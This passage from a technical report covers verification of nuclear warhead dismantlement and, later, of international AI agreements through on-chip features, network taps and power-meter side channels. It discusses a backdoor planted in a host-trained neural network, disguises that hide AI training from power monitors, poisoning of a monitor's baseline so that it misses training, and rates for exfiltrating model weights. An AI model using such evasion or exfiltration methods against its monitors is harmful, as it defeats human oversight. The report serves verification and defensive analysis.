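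5. A counter adds up the remaining pulses and displays the total in binary on a row of 16 LEDs. A count of 2,321, for example, appears as 0000100100010001. The operator times the measurement with a stopwatch.

Only the 15 parts of the amplifier in the circuit carry the detector's raw pulses. The later stages carry only selected pulses, timing signals and counts, so the host can concentrate its search for leaks on the amplifier.

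Kowitt and colleagues tried the barrier on uranium at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A foil of highly enriched uranium, 91.7 per cent of it uranium-235, stood in for a genuine weapon component. A plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, was the fake. The first window ran from 54 to 58 microseconds after the burst, when uranium-235 absorbs strongly. The second ran from 95 to 105 microseconds, when neither type of uranium has a resonance. Without the second window, a host could have imitated uranium-235 with any material that blocks neutrons of all energies. The last day's results were:

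| Target | 54–58 microseconds | 95–105 microseconds | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 2,321 counts in 4,424 seconds (0.52 per second) | 3,713 counts in 2,645 seconds (1.40 per second) | 0.374 |
| Depleted uranium | 1,383 counts in 2,207 seconds (0.63 per second) | 2,918 counts in 2,243 seconds (1.30 per second) | 0.482 |

Combining this day's data with an earlier day's gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium, compared with 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium. The difference is six standard deviations, and the chance of a difference that large arising at random is about one in a billion. An extra uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam was meant to keep the counts from revealing the target's composition.

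This is convincing evidence that the circuit can distinguish two very different materials, but weaker evidence about how the barrier would perform in an inspection. The six-standard-deviation figure leaves out one day when the neutron generator was unstable. The raw ratios from that day differ by only about three standard deviations. The team corrected them with a digital instrument, which is the kind of equipment the barrier is supposed to replace, and plans to make the same correction with an analogue circuit. The team has not yet tested the barrier on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

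Kowitt and colleagues state that they have not authenticated the detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator, all of which lie outside the 500 parts they propose to check. The detector and its cable carry every pulse before the amplifier removes any, so a host would have to certify them as carefully as the 15 parts. They also do not define a certification protocol, which would have to specify where parts may come from, how many to destroy in testing and how often to repeat the checks.

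The windows also need protection, because the operator sets them by adjusting a few variable resistors. In another test, the team moved a narrow window in steps across a tungsten resonance and reproduced the resonance's shape, which they suggest as a more thorough way to verify an object. But inspectors who could choose the windows freely could reconstruct the whole record of arrival times, much as repeated tests with different thresholds can reveal a warhead's plutonium mass.

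### Checking programmable logic while it is being designed

An analogue circuit is hard to adapt, since a new kind of measurement may require new hardware. Brotz expects future treaties to need more complex equipment and proposes a way for both sides to trust programmable chips. Inspectors would check the design at each stage of development instead of trying to understand the finished chip. For an FPGA, the process would be roughly as follows:

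1. The parties agree on a complete list of functions, and any function that is not on the list is forbidden.
2. Engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, and the inspectors compare the description with the list.
3. Software turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. The inspectors compare the netlist with the description.
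4. More software turns the netlist into the file that configures the chip, and the inspectors compare the file with the netlist.
5. Before each use, the inspectors compare the file on the chip with the approved one.

The final comparison is exact, and a single wrong bit is enough to reject the chip. The earlier comparisons are harder because the two versions being compared take different forms. Inspectors have to establish that the new version has the same functions as the old one and no others. Brotz calls these functional comparisons and accepts that they will probably leave some doubt. In 2019, many of the necessary tools were still research projects or did not exist.

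Brotz also suggests how to measure how well a comparison tool works. One organisation would prepare some faithful designs and some with functions secretly added or removed, and another would use the tool to try to tell them apart. The results would show how often the tool wrongly rejects a good design and how often it misses a change. The rate of missed changes is critical because each approved version becomes the reference for the next stage. If an extra function gets through one comparison, inspectors will treat it as part of the agreed design in later comparisons unless they go back to the original list.

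The chip industry already uses some tools of this kind to catch mistakes. *Assured Trust Through RTL to GDS Formal Equivalence* (Mannos, Michnovicz and colleagues) describes checking a custom chip's design from its first description to the data a factory uses to make the chip. Such checks cannot show what the factory built. They also do not cover the undisclosed functions that ISI describes in FPGAs, because these are part of the chip and not of the customer's design.

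Staged inspection works best when inspectors can follow the work from the start. Brotz expects comparisons to be harder and less certain if one side presents a finished system. In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) also require that nothing alter the system's functions while it operates. Step 5 is only a partial safeguard, because a doctored device could defeat it by supplying a clean copy of the file, just as a doctored TRIS processor could defeat the hash check.

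Polack and colleagues designed a detector that requires less trust in its processor. The detector is divided into simple modules, and data can pass through them in only one direction. The processor comes near the end of the chain, so it cannot send commands back to the detector. An earlier module sorts the pulses into a few energy bands, so the processor never receives the detailed spectrum. If the two parties supplied alternating modules, each could check the inputs and outputs of the other's. In 2020 the design still had no working prototypes. It would limit the information a rigged processor could obtain and what it could control, but the processor would still calculate the result and could report a pass for the wrong item.

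### Testing the whole instrument with secret inputs

Inspecting every part and every stage of the software takes a lot of work, and the inspectors may overlook something. Vavrek and colleagues' fuzz testing uses random settings to test the complete instrument at once, before and after the host has had it. They adapted it from a method programmers have used since the late 1980s to find software faults. The inspector keeps the settings secret, because a host that knew them could make the instrument behave correctly during the test.

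For their demonstration, they took 100 measurements of a caesium-137 source, each lasting 30 seconds. They varied the detector's amplification and pulse width at random, and in one of the two trials also the time on the computer's clock. After repeating the sequence, they gave each pair of spectra a chi-squared score, which allows for the randomness of radioactive decay:

score = (1/1,024) × Σ (a − b)² / (a + b).

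Here a and b are the counts in the same energy channel in the first and second measurements, and the sum covers all 1,024 channels. Random variation alone gives an average score of about 1. If each channel records 400 counts and somebody has altered the instrument to duplicate a tenth of them, the average score rises to about 3.

Vavrek and colleagues tried two kinds of tampering, one of which duplicated gamma rays during inspection hours, in this case a single hour. The test used random clock times spread over three hours, so about a third of the measurements should have fallen within that hour. With the alarm threshold at 2, the tampered instrument set off 38 alarms in 100 measurements and the clean instrument none.

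The other kind of malicious software adjusted the data when the total count differed from what the host expected. The unusual settings in the test also changed the total, so the software altered the test data too, which exposed it. This time 70 of the 100 scores crossed the threshold. Vavrek and colleagues had raised the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted between the two runs, and even then the clean instrument produced one false alarm.

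Drift limits how small a change the test can detect. With 400 counts in each channel, duplicating one count in a hundred raises the average score only to about 1.03, far below either threshold. A host could use tampering on that scale to hold back 1 per cent of the material in every warhead. Longer measurements and a more stable detector would allow the test to detect smaller changes.

The test can also miss tampering that is rarely triggered. If a switch operated during only one minute of the week, testing at 100 random times that week would have about a 1 per cent chance of including that minute. A trigger that needs several conditions at once, or one that responds only to weapons material, is even harder to find. Vavrek and colleagues also warn that malicious software could delete itself after the warhead measurement, before the second run.

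Fuzz testing suits an open instrument much better than an information barrier. The tester has to vary settings and compare detailed results, but designers deliberately give barriers such as TRIS few controls, and a barrier's result is usually only a few bits. Vavrek and colleagues therefore see fuzz testing as one tool among many for making cheating harder and more expensive. It also does little to protect the host's information, because an instrument could produce perfect spectra while sending copies of them elsewhere.

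### What a proof about software leaves out

A mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs tried. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used such proofs for software that AI agents had written and no human had reviewed. The programs check the work of solvers, which search for solutions to logical problems. When a solver reports that no solution exists, there is no solution to check, so the solver also supplies a step-by-step argument for a separate checker to examine. Philipp's agents proved that if one of their checkers accepts this argument, the problem has no solution.

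For a warhead detector, the equivalent would be a proof that the lamp never turns green for the wrong item. Such a proof would be very valuable to an inspector, but Philipp points out that a checker could satisfy the theorem and still copy its input to an extra output. In a warhead detector, that input would be the secret spectrum, so the host should refuse to certify such software even though the inspector could authenticate it.

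The theorem also leaves a gap in authentication because it only covers what happens when the checker accepts an argument. A checker that rejected valid arguments on a hidden trigger would still satisfy it. A detector with the same fault would show a red light for a genuine warhead. Philipp did not build such a checker, but the possibility follows from the wording of the theorem. Only a review of the specification would find the omission, and fixing it would require further proofs, for example that the checker accepts every valid argument.

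Philipp found a more practical gap between the calculation and the displayed result. Six deliberate changes to the code that reports the verdict all passed verification at first. One altered checker printed "verified" for every argument it had rejected. Philipp then extended the proofs to cover where the program selects its verdict, and all six altered versions failed verification. The proofs still don't cover the few routines that print the words, and a separate tool checks only that nobody has changed them. A detector's lamp and its wiring would likewise be outside the proofs and checked only for changes.

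The parties could write a ban on extra outputs into the specification, but a proof would cover only the outputs described there. Philipp does not consider attacks on hardware, such as a transmitter hidden in the processor, which could leak the spectrum even if the software met every requirement.

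## Measurements that never record the secret

A hidden transmitter can leak a warhead's spectrum only if the detector records it. Physicists at Princeton University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have therefore designed measurements that combine the warhead's signal with something only the host knows, so that the secret never exists in readable form. The inspector can look at all the data, so the host does not need an information barrier.

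The Princeton design adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) traces these proofs to the 1980s. The verifier usually sets random challenges, which an honest prover can always meet but a dishonest one can meet only by luck.

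Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 37, she secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket. Both buckets then hold 100, the total they agreed on beforehand, so Bob learns nothing about the 37.

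If the second cup held only 30, Alice could put 70 marbles in the second bucket. But Bob would have an even chance of pairing the cups with the wrong buckets, which would then hold 107 and 93. Over five rounds, she would have one chance in 32 of escaping detection.

### Filling detectors to an agreed total

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaced the marbles with neutrons. A generator fires fast neutrons through an object towards an array of detectors. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image like an X-ray, which the inspector must not see.

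The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. A tube therefore adds up its exposures without any electronics, and the host can put some bubbles in it beforehand. One round works as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a reference item that both accept as genuine. They also agree on the total number of bubbles that a detector would show with nothing in the beam.
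2. The inspector chooses an orientation for the items.
3. The host knows how many bubbles a genuine item would add at each position. It brings sets of detectors preloaded with the remainder, under opaque covers.
4. The inspector decides at random which set to use with the reference item and which with the item being tested.
5. Each item receives the same number of neutrons, and both sides monitor the source.
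6. They uncover the detectors and count the bubbles.

In a simulation for *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston used an agreed total of 1,000 bubbles per detector. Suppose a genuine item would add 400 bubbles to the detector behind its thickest part and 750 to one near its edge. The host preloads these detectors with 600 and 250 bubbles, so both finish at about 1,000.

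Now suppose that the host presents a fake that would add 460 bubbles behind the thickest part. It could bring one set of detectors made for the genuine item and one made for the fake:

| Item in the beam | Detector preloaded for the genuine item (600) | Detector preloaded for the fake (540) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine item (adds 400) | 1,000 | 940 |
| Fake (adds 460) | 1,060 | 1,000 |

The fake passes if the inspector happens to pair each item with the set intended for it, but with the opposite pairing both totals are wrong. The wrong totals also reveal something about the items, so a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets, which John Finney of University College London described to Physics World as a "nice twist".

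With more items, a cheat is less likely to get the pairing right by luck. If the host hides one fake among 25 items and a reference, only one set in 26 suits the fake, so the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of exposing it. That figure assumes that a wrong pairing always shows. Philippe and colleagues also allow for measurement error. With ten items including the reference, and a 10 per cent chance that a wrong pairing goes unnoticed, the host escapes with probability

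1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 19%.

The host has the same chance of escaping detection whether it fakes one of the nine tested items or all nine, because only one set has to be paired correctly. A second independent round reduces the chance to about 4 per cent.

### Why the preload has to be noisy

Neutrons arrive at random, so the count in a detector that averages 1,000 bubbles will typically be about 32 above or below that figure (the square root of 1,000). In the example, the fake differed from the genuine item by 60 bubbles, which is less than twice this typical error, so one detector could not reliably tell them apart.

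Glaser and colleagues simulated a ball of concentric shells, used to calibrate weapon-imaging equipment, and a fake in which lead replaced the tungsten. They needed 60 to 65 detectors to miss fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes, with an alarm threshold that wrongly flagged one genuine item in 20. Flagged items would be tested again. Raising the total to 5,000 bubbles also helps, because the same 6 per cent difference is then 300 bubbles, more than four times the typical error of 71.

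The noise can also reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 600 bubbles every time, only the 400 from the measurement would vary, by about 20, the square root of 400. The total near the edge would vary by about 27, the square root of 750. After enough measurements, an inspector could square these variations and recover 400 and 750, even though every average was 1,000.

The preload must therefore vary at random too. If it averages 600 and varies as neutron counts do, the total varies by √(600 + 400), or about 32, at every position. The host can produce this variation by exposing the detector to the bare neutron beam for a shorter time.

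### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood and put a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. Each exposure lasted about four minutes. They kept each count to about 120 bubbles because bubbles hide one another in photographs. They then added the counts from ten exposures to reach a total of 1,191.

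They then calculated a chi-squared score for the seven totals. Random variation alone gives a score of about 7.

| Item | Score | Chance of a score this high from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

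The last fake would fail a test whose threshold rejects one honest item in 20, but pass a test that rejects only one in 100. Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

The experiment is good evidence that preloading works. However, every item faced detectors preloaded for the reference, so the team did not test the inspector's random choice against a cheating host. The noise also contained some secret information, because the team had measured the reference item's count with limited precision and part of the noise therefore depended on that count. A host could reduce this part by measuring the reference for longer.

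The items contained no nuclear material. Fast neutrons distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a host might pass off reactor-grade plutonium as weapons-grade. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) proposed adding slower neutrons, which affect plutonium isotopes differently. In their simulation with a total of 10,000, this exposed a plutonium ball that was 81.2 per cent plutonium-239 instead of 93.7 per cent.

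### Masks that scramble a spectrum

The MIT methods are better at recognising isotopes but protect secrets less completely. The inspector sees a spectrum of the warhead combined with a mask that the host has made and kept secret.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes a test that sends a beam of high-energy X-rays through the inspected object. Atomic nuclei absorb X-rays of specific energies and then re-emit them, an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. Uranium in the object removes some of the X-rays at uranium's energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil that also contains uranium and makes it glow at those energies. More uranium in the object makes the glow fainter. Lead shields block radiation that would otherwise reach the detectors directly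 from the object. Only the host knows how thick the foil is, so the brightness alone does not show how much uranium the object contains.

The genuine items were plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. In the fakes, lead of the same mass replaced some or all of the uranium. Three measurements of all-lead fakes differed from the genuine item by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations. A fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6, and a genuine item measured again the next day differed by 1.7. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would have sorted every item correctly, but a threshold of five would have missed the half-lead fake.

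R. Scott Kemp, whose team had proposed the method in 2016, called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. The experiment does not support such a strong claim, since it included no fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. The items tested were also much thinner than published models of real warheads. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need between 15 minutes and five hours to measure a realistic warhead in each orientation.

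They acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge, because one isotope produces several peaks, which an inspector might combine to work out the amounts in the object and the foil separately. Their remedy is to put extra plates of secret thickness in front of the object, so that the inspector can calculate only an upper limit.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) simulates a mask for a plutonium pit that is thick where the pit is thin, and vice versa. Neutrons crossing both always pass through the same amount of material, so the image looks like that of a flat plate.

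Engel and Danagoulian tested a simpler version with flat plates as the mask and a single detector that recorded the neutrons' energies. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, and the genuine item was a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten. Each measurement took about five minutes. The test rejected cylinders with 50 and 90 per cent tungsten. A box with the same layers as the cylinder passed when it faced the beam, because the beam was narrower than either object. The box failed when the team turned it by 45 or 90 degrees, while the genuine cylinder passed at all three angles.

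The host needs a new mask for every angle, or the inspector could compare the measurements and work out the object's shape. Turning the object does not expose every fake, since hollow balls of different diameters can look alike from all sides if their walls are equally thick. Engel and Danagoulian suggest also moving the object sideways by a random distance.

They do not claim that the method is zero-knowledge, because the inspector learns an upper limit on the amount of material in the object. In their simulations, a mask containing 1.8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium made this limit too high to be useful. The method works best on a bare pit. In a published estimate, one Soviet design has about 6.5 centimetres of explosive around the pit, enough to block all but about one neutron in a thousand. The host would therefore have to take the warhead apart before the measurement, out of the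 inspectors' sight. Kowitt and colleagues later combined a secret uranium foil with their analogue circuit, so that inspectors would not see the full spectrum even in scrambled form.

### What authentication and certification still cover

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's 2014 paper describes the sensitive information as "never measured". This is accurate for the final count in an honest round that goes to plan. But the preload or mask is itself a secret, and both sides still have a good deal to check:

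| What they must trust | What the inspector must authenticate | What the host must certify |
|---|---|---|
| Reference item | It is a real warhead or pit | Inspectors guarding it cannot study its design |
| Detectors | They respond to the radiation | They keep no other record of the secret |
| Preload or mask | It does not favour the fake | Inspectors cannot measure it separately |
| Beam | Both items receive the same dose | The dose matches the preload |
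| Custody between steps | Nobody swaps an item, detector or mask | Nobody examines one without permission |

The bubble detectors are easier to authenticate than an information barrier. After a correct result, every tube shows the same unclassified total, so the inspector can ask to test the tubes that made the measurement, whereas a barrier that has measured a warhead has to stay with the host. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia also judged, in their review *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, that the inspector's last-minute choice could reduce the need to authenticate equipment.

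It does not remove that need. A host could bring tubes that already contain 1,000 bubbles and no longer respond to neutrons, and then any object would pass. Random pairing would not help, because all the sets would be equally useless. Philippe and colleagues therefore let the inspector take home spare detectors from the same stock. After the measurement, the inspector also picks some of the used tubes for another test, in which pressure removes their bubbles and a new exposure to neutrons shows whether they still work.

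The host must ensure that a used tube reveals only the total number of bubbles. Old bubbles must look the same as new ones, or the inspector could count the preload. Neutrons can also make the tube slightly radioactive, which might help an inspector separate the earlier exposure from the later one. Philippe and colleagues let the inspector count bubbles only by an agreed method and prohibit measuring this radioactivity. The host's need for secrecy therefore still limits how freely the inspector can examine the equipment.

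An error in the beam can reveal an honest host's secret. If the generator delivers only 90 per cent of the agreed neutrons, the two detectors in the earlier example finish at about 960 and 925. An inspector who knows the dose can multiply the shortfalls of 40 and 75 by ten to recover the secret counts, though noise would make a single measurement imprecise. If the beam does not run at all, the detectors show only the preload. Kowitt and colleagues found that count rates with their neutron generator varied by more than 15 per cent in a single day, so the two sides cannot assume a steady dose. In the Princeton protocol, each side monitors the source with its own apparatus. If the inspector's monitor is electronic, the host has to certify one more instrument for use near a warhead.

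A slightly misplaced warhead causes a similar leak, because its edges appear as lines of high and low counts. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector doesn't know where each detector stood. They add that even the spread of the counts might reveal something.

Glaser and Goldston propose that the two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host would check the detectors privately and release them only if they held no secrets, and the inspector could then compare them with the photographs. This protects an honest host from revealing a secret by accident. But if the private check shows a cheating host that the inspector's pairing has exposed a fake, the host can blame a misplaced item and refuse to release the detectors.

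Inspectors will also want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trust it. Marleau and colleagues point out that any rejection with a real preload would probably reveal sensitive information. The two sides could test with unclassified objects instead, but those tests would have the same weakness as a barrier's open-mode tests.

The MIT methods need more conventional checks because their detectors are electronic and record a spectrum. The mask makes that spectrum much less revealing, but the host must ensure that nobody takes a measurement without it. The inspector must ensure that nobody changes the mask between measuring the reference item and measuring the item being tested. Joint custody could serve both purposes. A mask that blocked nearly all the neutrons would make every item look alike, so Engel and Danagoulian propose that the parties agree on a minimum count rate.

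### The reference item

All these methods show only that two objects match. Marleau and colleagues note that all the items a host declares could be identical and still be no different from empty containers. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), they conclude that the Princeton protocol moves the problem of authenticating a warhead elsewhere. Britain and Norway faced this initialisation problem with their mock bomb.

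The usual answer is to take the reference from a deployed missile, where a fake is unlikely. Hecla and Danagoulian describe how this might work:

1. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and choose a warhead at random.
2. Both sides guard it on the way to the dismantlement site.
3. The host takes apart the reference warhead and the one being tested behind a curtain, in an area that nothing can enter or leave. It puts the pits in marked boxes and the other parts in unmarked ones.
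4. The inspectors check the unmarked boxes with a Geiger counter. If these are not radioactive, the pits must be in the marked boxes.
5. The two sides compare the pits.

Inspectors could also take warheads from several missiles and compare them with one another. To cheat, a host would then need matching fakes on all the missiles the inspectors chose, which would weaken its own deterrent.

This is a plausible way to find a genuine warhead, but the inspector must also be sure that every later comparison uses the same object. Systems such as TRIS store a signed record of the reference. The Princeton protocol instead requires the reference item itself, which may have to remain available for years on the host's territory, under the kind of seals that Johnston and Warner found easy to fake. Kowitt and colleagues observe that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads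 under an agreement, so custody of a reference warhead remains untested between rivals.

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have proposed verifying warheads without a reference. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that matching can leak information about the reference and works only for warheads of the same design. They would train a neural network on simulated measurements to judge, from the results of a randomised, interactive test, whether an object is a real warhead. According to CoinGeek's *China launches first AI-based nuclear warhead inspector*, the design includes a polythene wall with 400 holes to keep classified data from the AI system. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the team had completed only the first step and withheld data on warheads and their components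 because it was classified.

With the network, the two sides would not need to guard a reference warhead, but they would need to authenticate the network itself. Accurate simulations require warhead designs, which the host would not share. If the host trained the network, it could make the network accept a particular fake. This hidden switch would be spread across the network's numerical settings, so an inspector would have no separate circuit or line of code to find. If the inspector trained the network on guesses about the host's designs, it might reject genuine warheads.

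## What a verification device could leak from an AI data centre

A neural network that judges warheads would be part of the inspectors' equipment, but under proposed agreements on AI, inspectors would have to check the neural networks themselves. A treaty might cap the computing power that a country uses to train a model, or require safety tests before a company offers a powerful model to the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explores how inspectors could check such rules by monitoring the specialised chips that train and run large models. It covers only projects that use thousands of these chips for several months.

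The host would declare what its chips had been doing. The inspector would then have to establish that the declaration was accurate, that the declared work obeyed the rules, that the chips had done no other large-scale work, and that the host had no hidden data centres. The study groups the ways of doing this into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

- Security features inside the AI chips record what the chips run.
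- Network taps copy the data that travel between chips or servers.
- Analogue sensors, such as power meters, show whether the chips' physical activity fits the declaration.
- Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way to report violations.
- Inspectors interview employees about their work.
- National intelligence agencies look for violations with their own sources.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. These layers can also leak secrets, since an engineer can explain a training method in one conversation, so the study suggests limiting interviews to agreed questions. Chip features, taps and sensors raise the familiar certification problem because they put monitoring equipment inside the host's data centre.

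### What each device sees

The host has four main kinds of secret. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A rival could use the training algorithms and code to improve its own models. The data include training material and users' messages, some of which may contain medical records or classified intelligence. The work schedule shows when the host is training a new model and how busy its service is.

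| Secret | On-chip features | Network tap | Power meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Visible in the chip's memory | Visible between chips, but seldom at the building's outside connection | Not directly visible |
| Algorithms and code | Visible as they run | Partly visible in the programs and data sent to the chips | Clues to the model's structure |
| Training data and user traffic | Visible | Visible unless encrypted | Kind of work, but not its content |
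| Work schedule | Visible | Visible | Visible |

On-chip monitoring would combine secure boot with Confidential Computing. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then log everything the chip does. Confidential Computing lets an approved program process encrypted data without revealing them to either party. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted it for confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. Between rivals, however, a flaw in the chip's defences could expose the host's secrets. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

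Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power. A verifier reading these counters would learn the host's schedule but not its weights or users' messages. However, Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a determined host.

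The data a network tap could leak depends on where it is installed. A tap between individual chips could copy weights and intermediate results, but engineers would have to modify some of the fastest and most proprietary parts of the system to install it. Taps between servers are easier to install but have access to less information. Even there, data may pass at 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to record random samples.

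Encrypting the traffic would hide it from the tap as well as from thieves. For the tap to be useful, the host has to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys, and either choice could help an attacker who has nothing to do with the treaty.

### What power measurements reveal

A meter outside the chip records only how the chip's current or power changes over time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how much this reveals. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

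Training stood out mainly because the chip periodically pauses its heavy calculations to update the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising this, and tested a classifier on each disguise after showing it the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99 per cent of the training. For the fourth, which mixed small updates with ordinary inference, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent.

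The probe took ten million readings a second, but the classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256. A host could therefore insist on a much slower meter, which would carry less unintended information and still be almost as useful to the inspector.

Power use can also reveal something about a model's design. *Energon* (2025) compared the power use of graphics chips running various transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The patterns differed with the number of layers and the number of attention heads (parallel units that relate parts of the input to one another), and popular models each had a recognisable pattern. This is good evidence that somebody could recognise a known model from a chip's power use, but weaker evidence that a meter on a whole building would reveal the design of an unknown one.

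Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that recovered the designs and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model were active. Their own experiment attempted neither. Still, these attacks give a host reason to certify the exact sensor, its position and its sampling rate, rather than assume that all analogue sensors are harmless.

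Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looked for any departure from the declared work rather than for training specifically. Kimpson fitted the monitor only to recordings of permitted activity on one H200 GPU (reading prompts, generating answers and idling). It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

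In the experiment, which used one small model, a monitor trained only to recognise answer generation flagged every recording of prompt reading. The current therefore differs between the two activities, and an inspector with the full recording could probably estimate how busy an honest host's service was.

Kimpson compares the recordings of permitted work to the template in warhead verification. Either can hide cheating if it is compromised. When about 90 seconds of training got into the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training completely. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have had no sign of the problem.

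A meter for a whole building records much less detail. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that took at least two readings a second. In large training runs, chips alternate between intense calculation and communication with each other, typically about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the building's power use. In five-minute observations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of observations without a main training run.

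The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of these observations, but at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs were still detectable over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. The method has not been tested in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm could be mistaken for training.

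Such a meter mainly leaks the host's schedule. The rhythm of its readings also depends on the size of the model, the hardware and how the host divides the work. A rival might infer something about these from the rhythm, although many combinations could produce the same one.

### How long a secret takes to leave

A tap can see every secret in the building and still leak very little if hardly any data can leave it. The least time that a theft takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate at which data can escape. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 8 trillion bits. At 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second, copying it would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. The other sizes below are illustrative:

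| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per day | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights | 8 trillion | 22 billion years | 250 years | 93 days |
| A 10-kilobyte training recipe | 80,000 | 219 years | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| A 1,000-character message from a user | 8,000 | 22 years | 8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Whether the host was training, for each hour of a year | 8,760 | 24 years | 9 seconds | 0.009 seconds |

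Limits on data rate therefore protect weights far better than ideas. At 1 kilobit per second, stealing a large model would be pointless because it would be obsolete long before the copy was complete. A training recipe could leak within minutes at the same rate. Even with a limit of one bit a day, a rival could learn daily whether the host is training.

The limit has to apply to the whole data centre. If 10,000 devices could each leak a different part of the model at 1 kilobit per second, together they could leak all trillion weights in about nine days. For the theft to take at least a year, the host would have to keep the total below about 250 kilobits per second. Smaller models would take less time to steal. At 1 kilobit per second, a model with ten billion weights would take only two and a half years.

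The same calculation gives a ceiling on what a sensor's own output could carry:

- Kimpson's probe produced about 200,000 readings a second at 16 bits each, or 3.2 megabits per second. In theory, that is enough for a trillion weights in 29 days.
- A building's meter that takes two 16-bit readings a second produces 32 bits per second. The weights would take almost 8,000 years, but the recipe only 42 minutes.
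- An alarm light that can change once a second carries at most one bit per second. The recipe would take 22 hours.

An ordinary power recording contains far less information about the weights than this, and electrical noise would reduce the maximum that could leak. But someone who had compromised the chips' software might make the chips vary their power use to send a message. The host would therefore have good reason to keep the recording on site and release only the alarm, just as a warhead detector shows only its lamps. Counting leakage in bits, as Reinhardt and colleagues did for information barriers, would help the two sides agree on a limit.

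A limit on transmission does not stop someone from carrying the data out. A trillion weights at 8 bits each fit on a one-terabyte drive small enough to carry in a pocket. The host also has to search people as they leave and control what happens to used equipment.

### Hashes, secured clusters and delay

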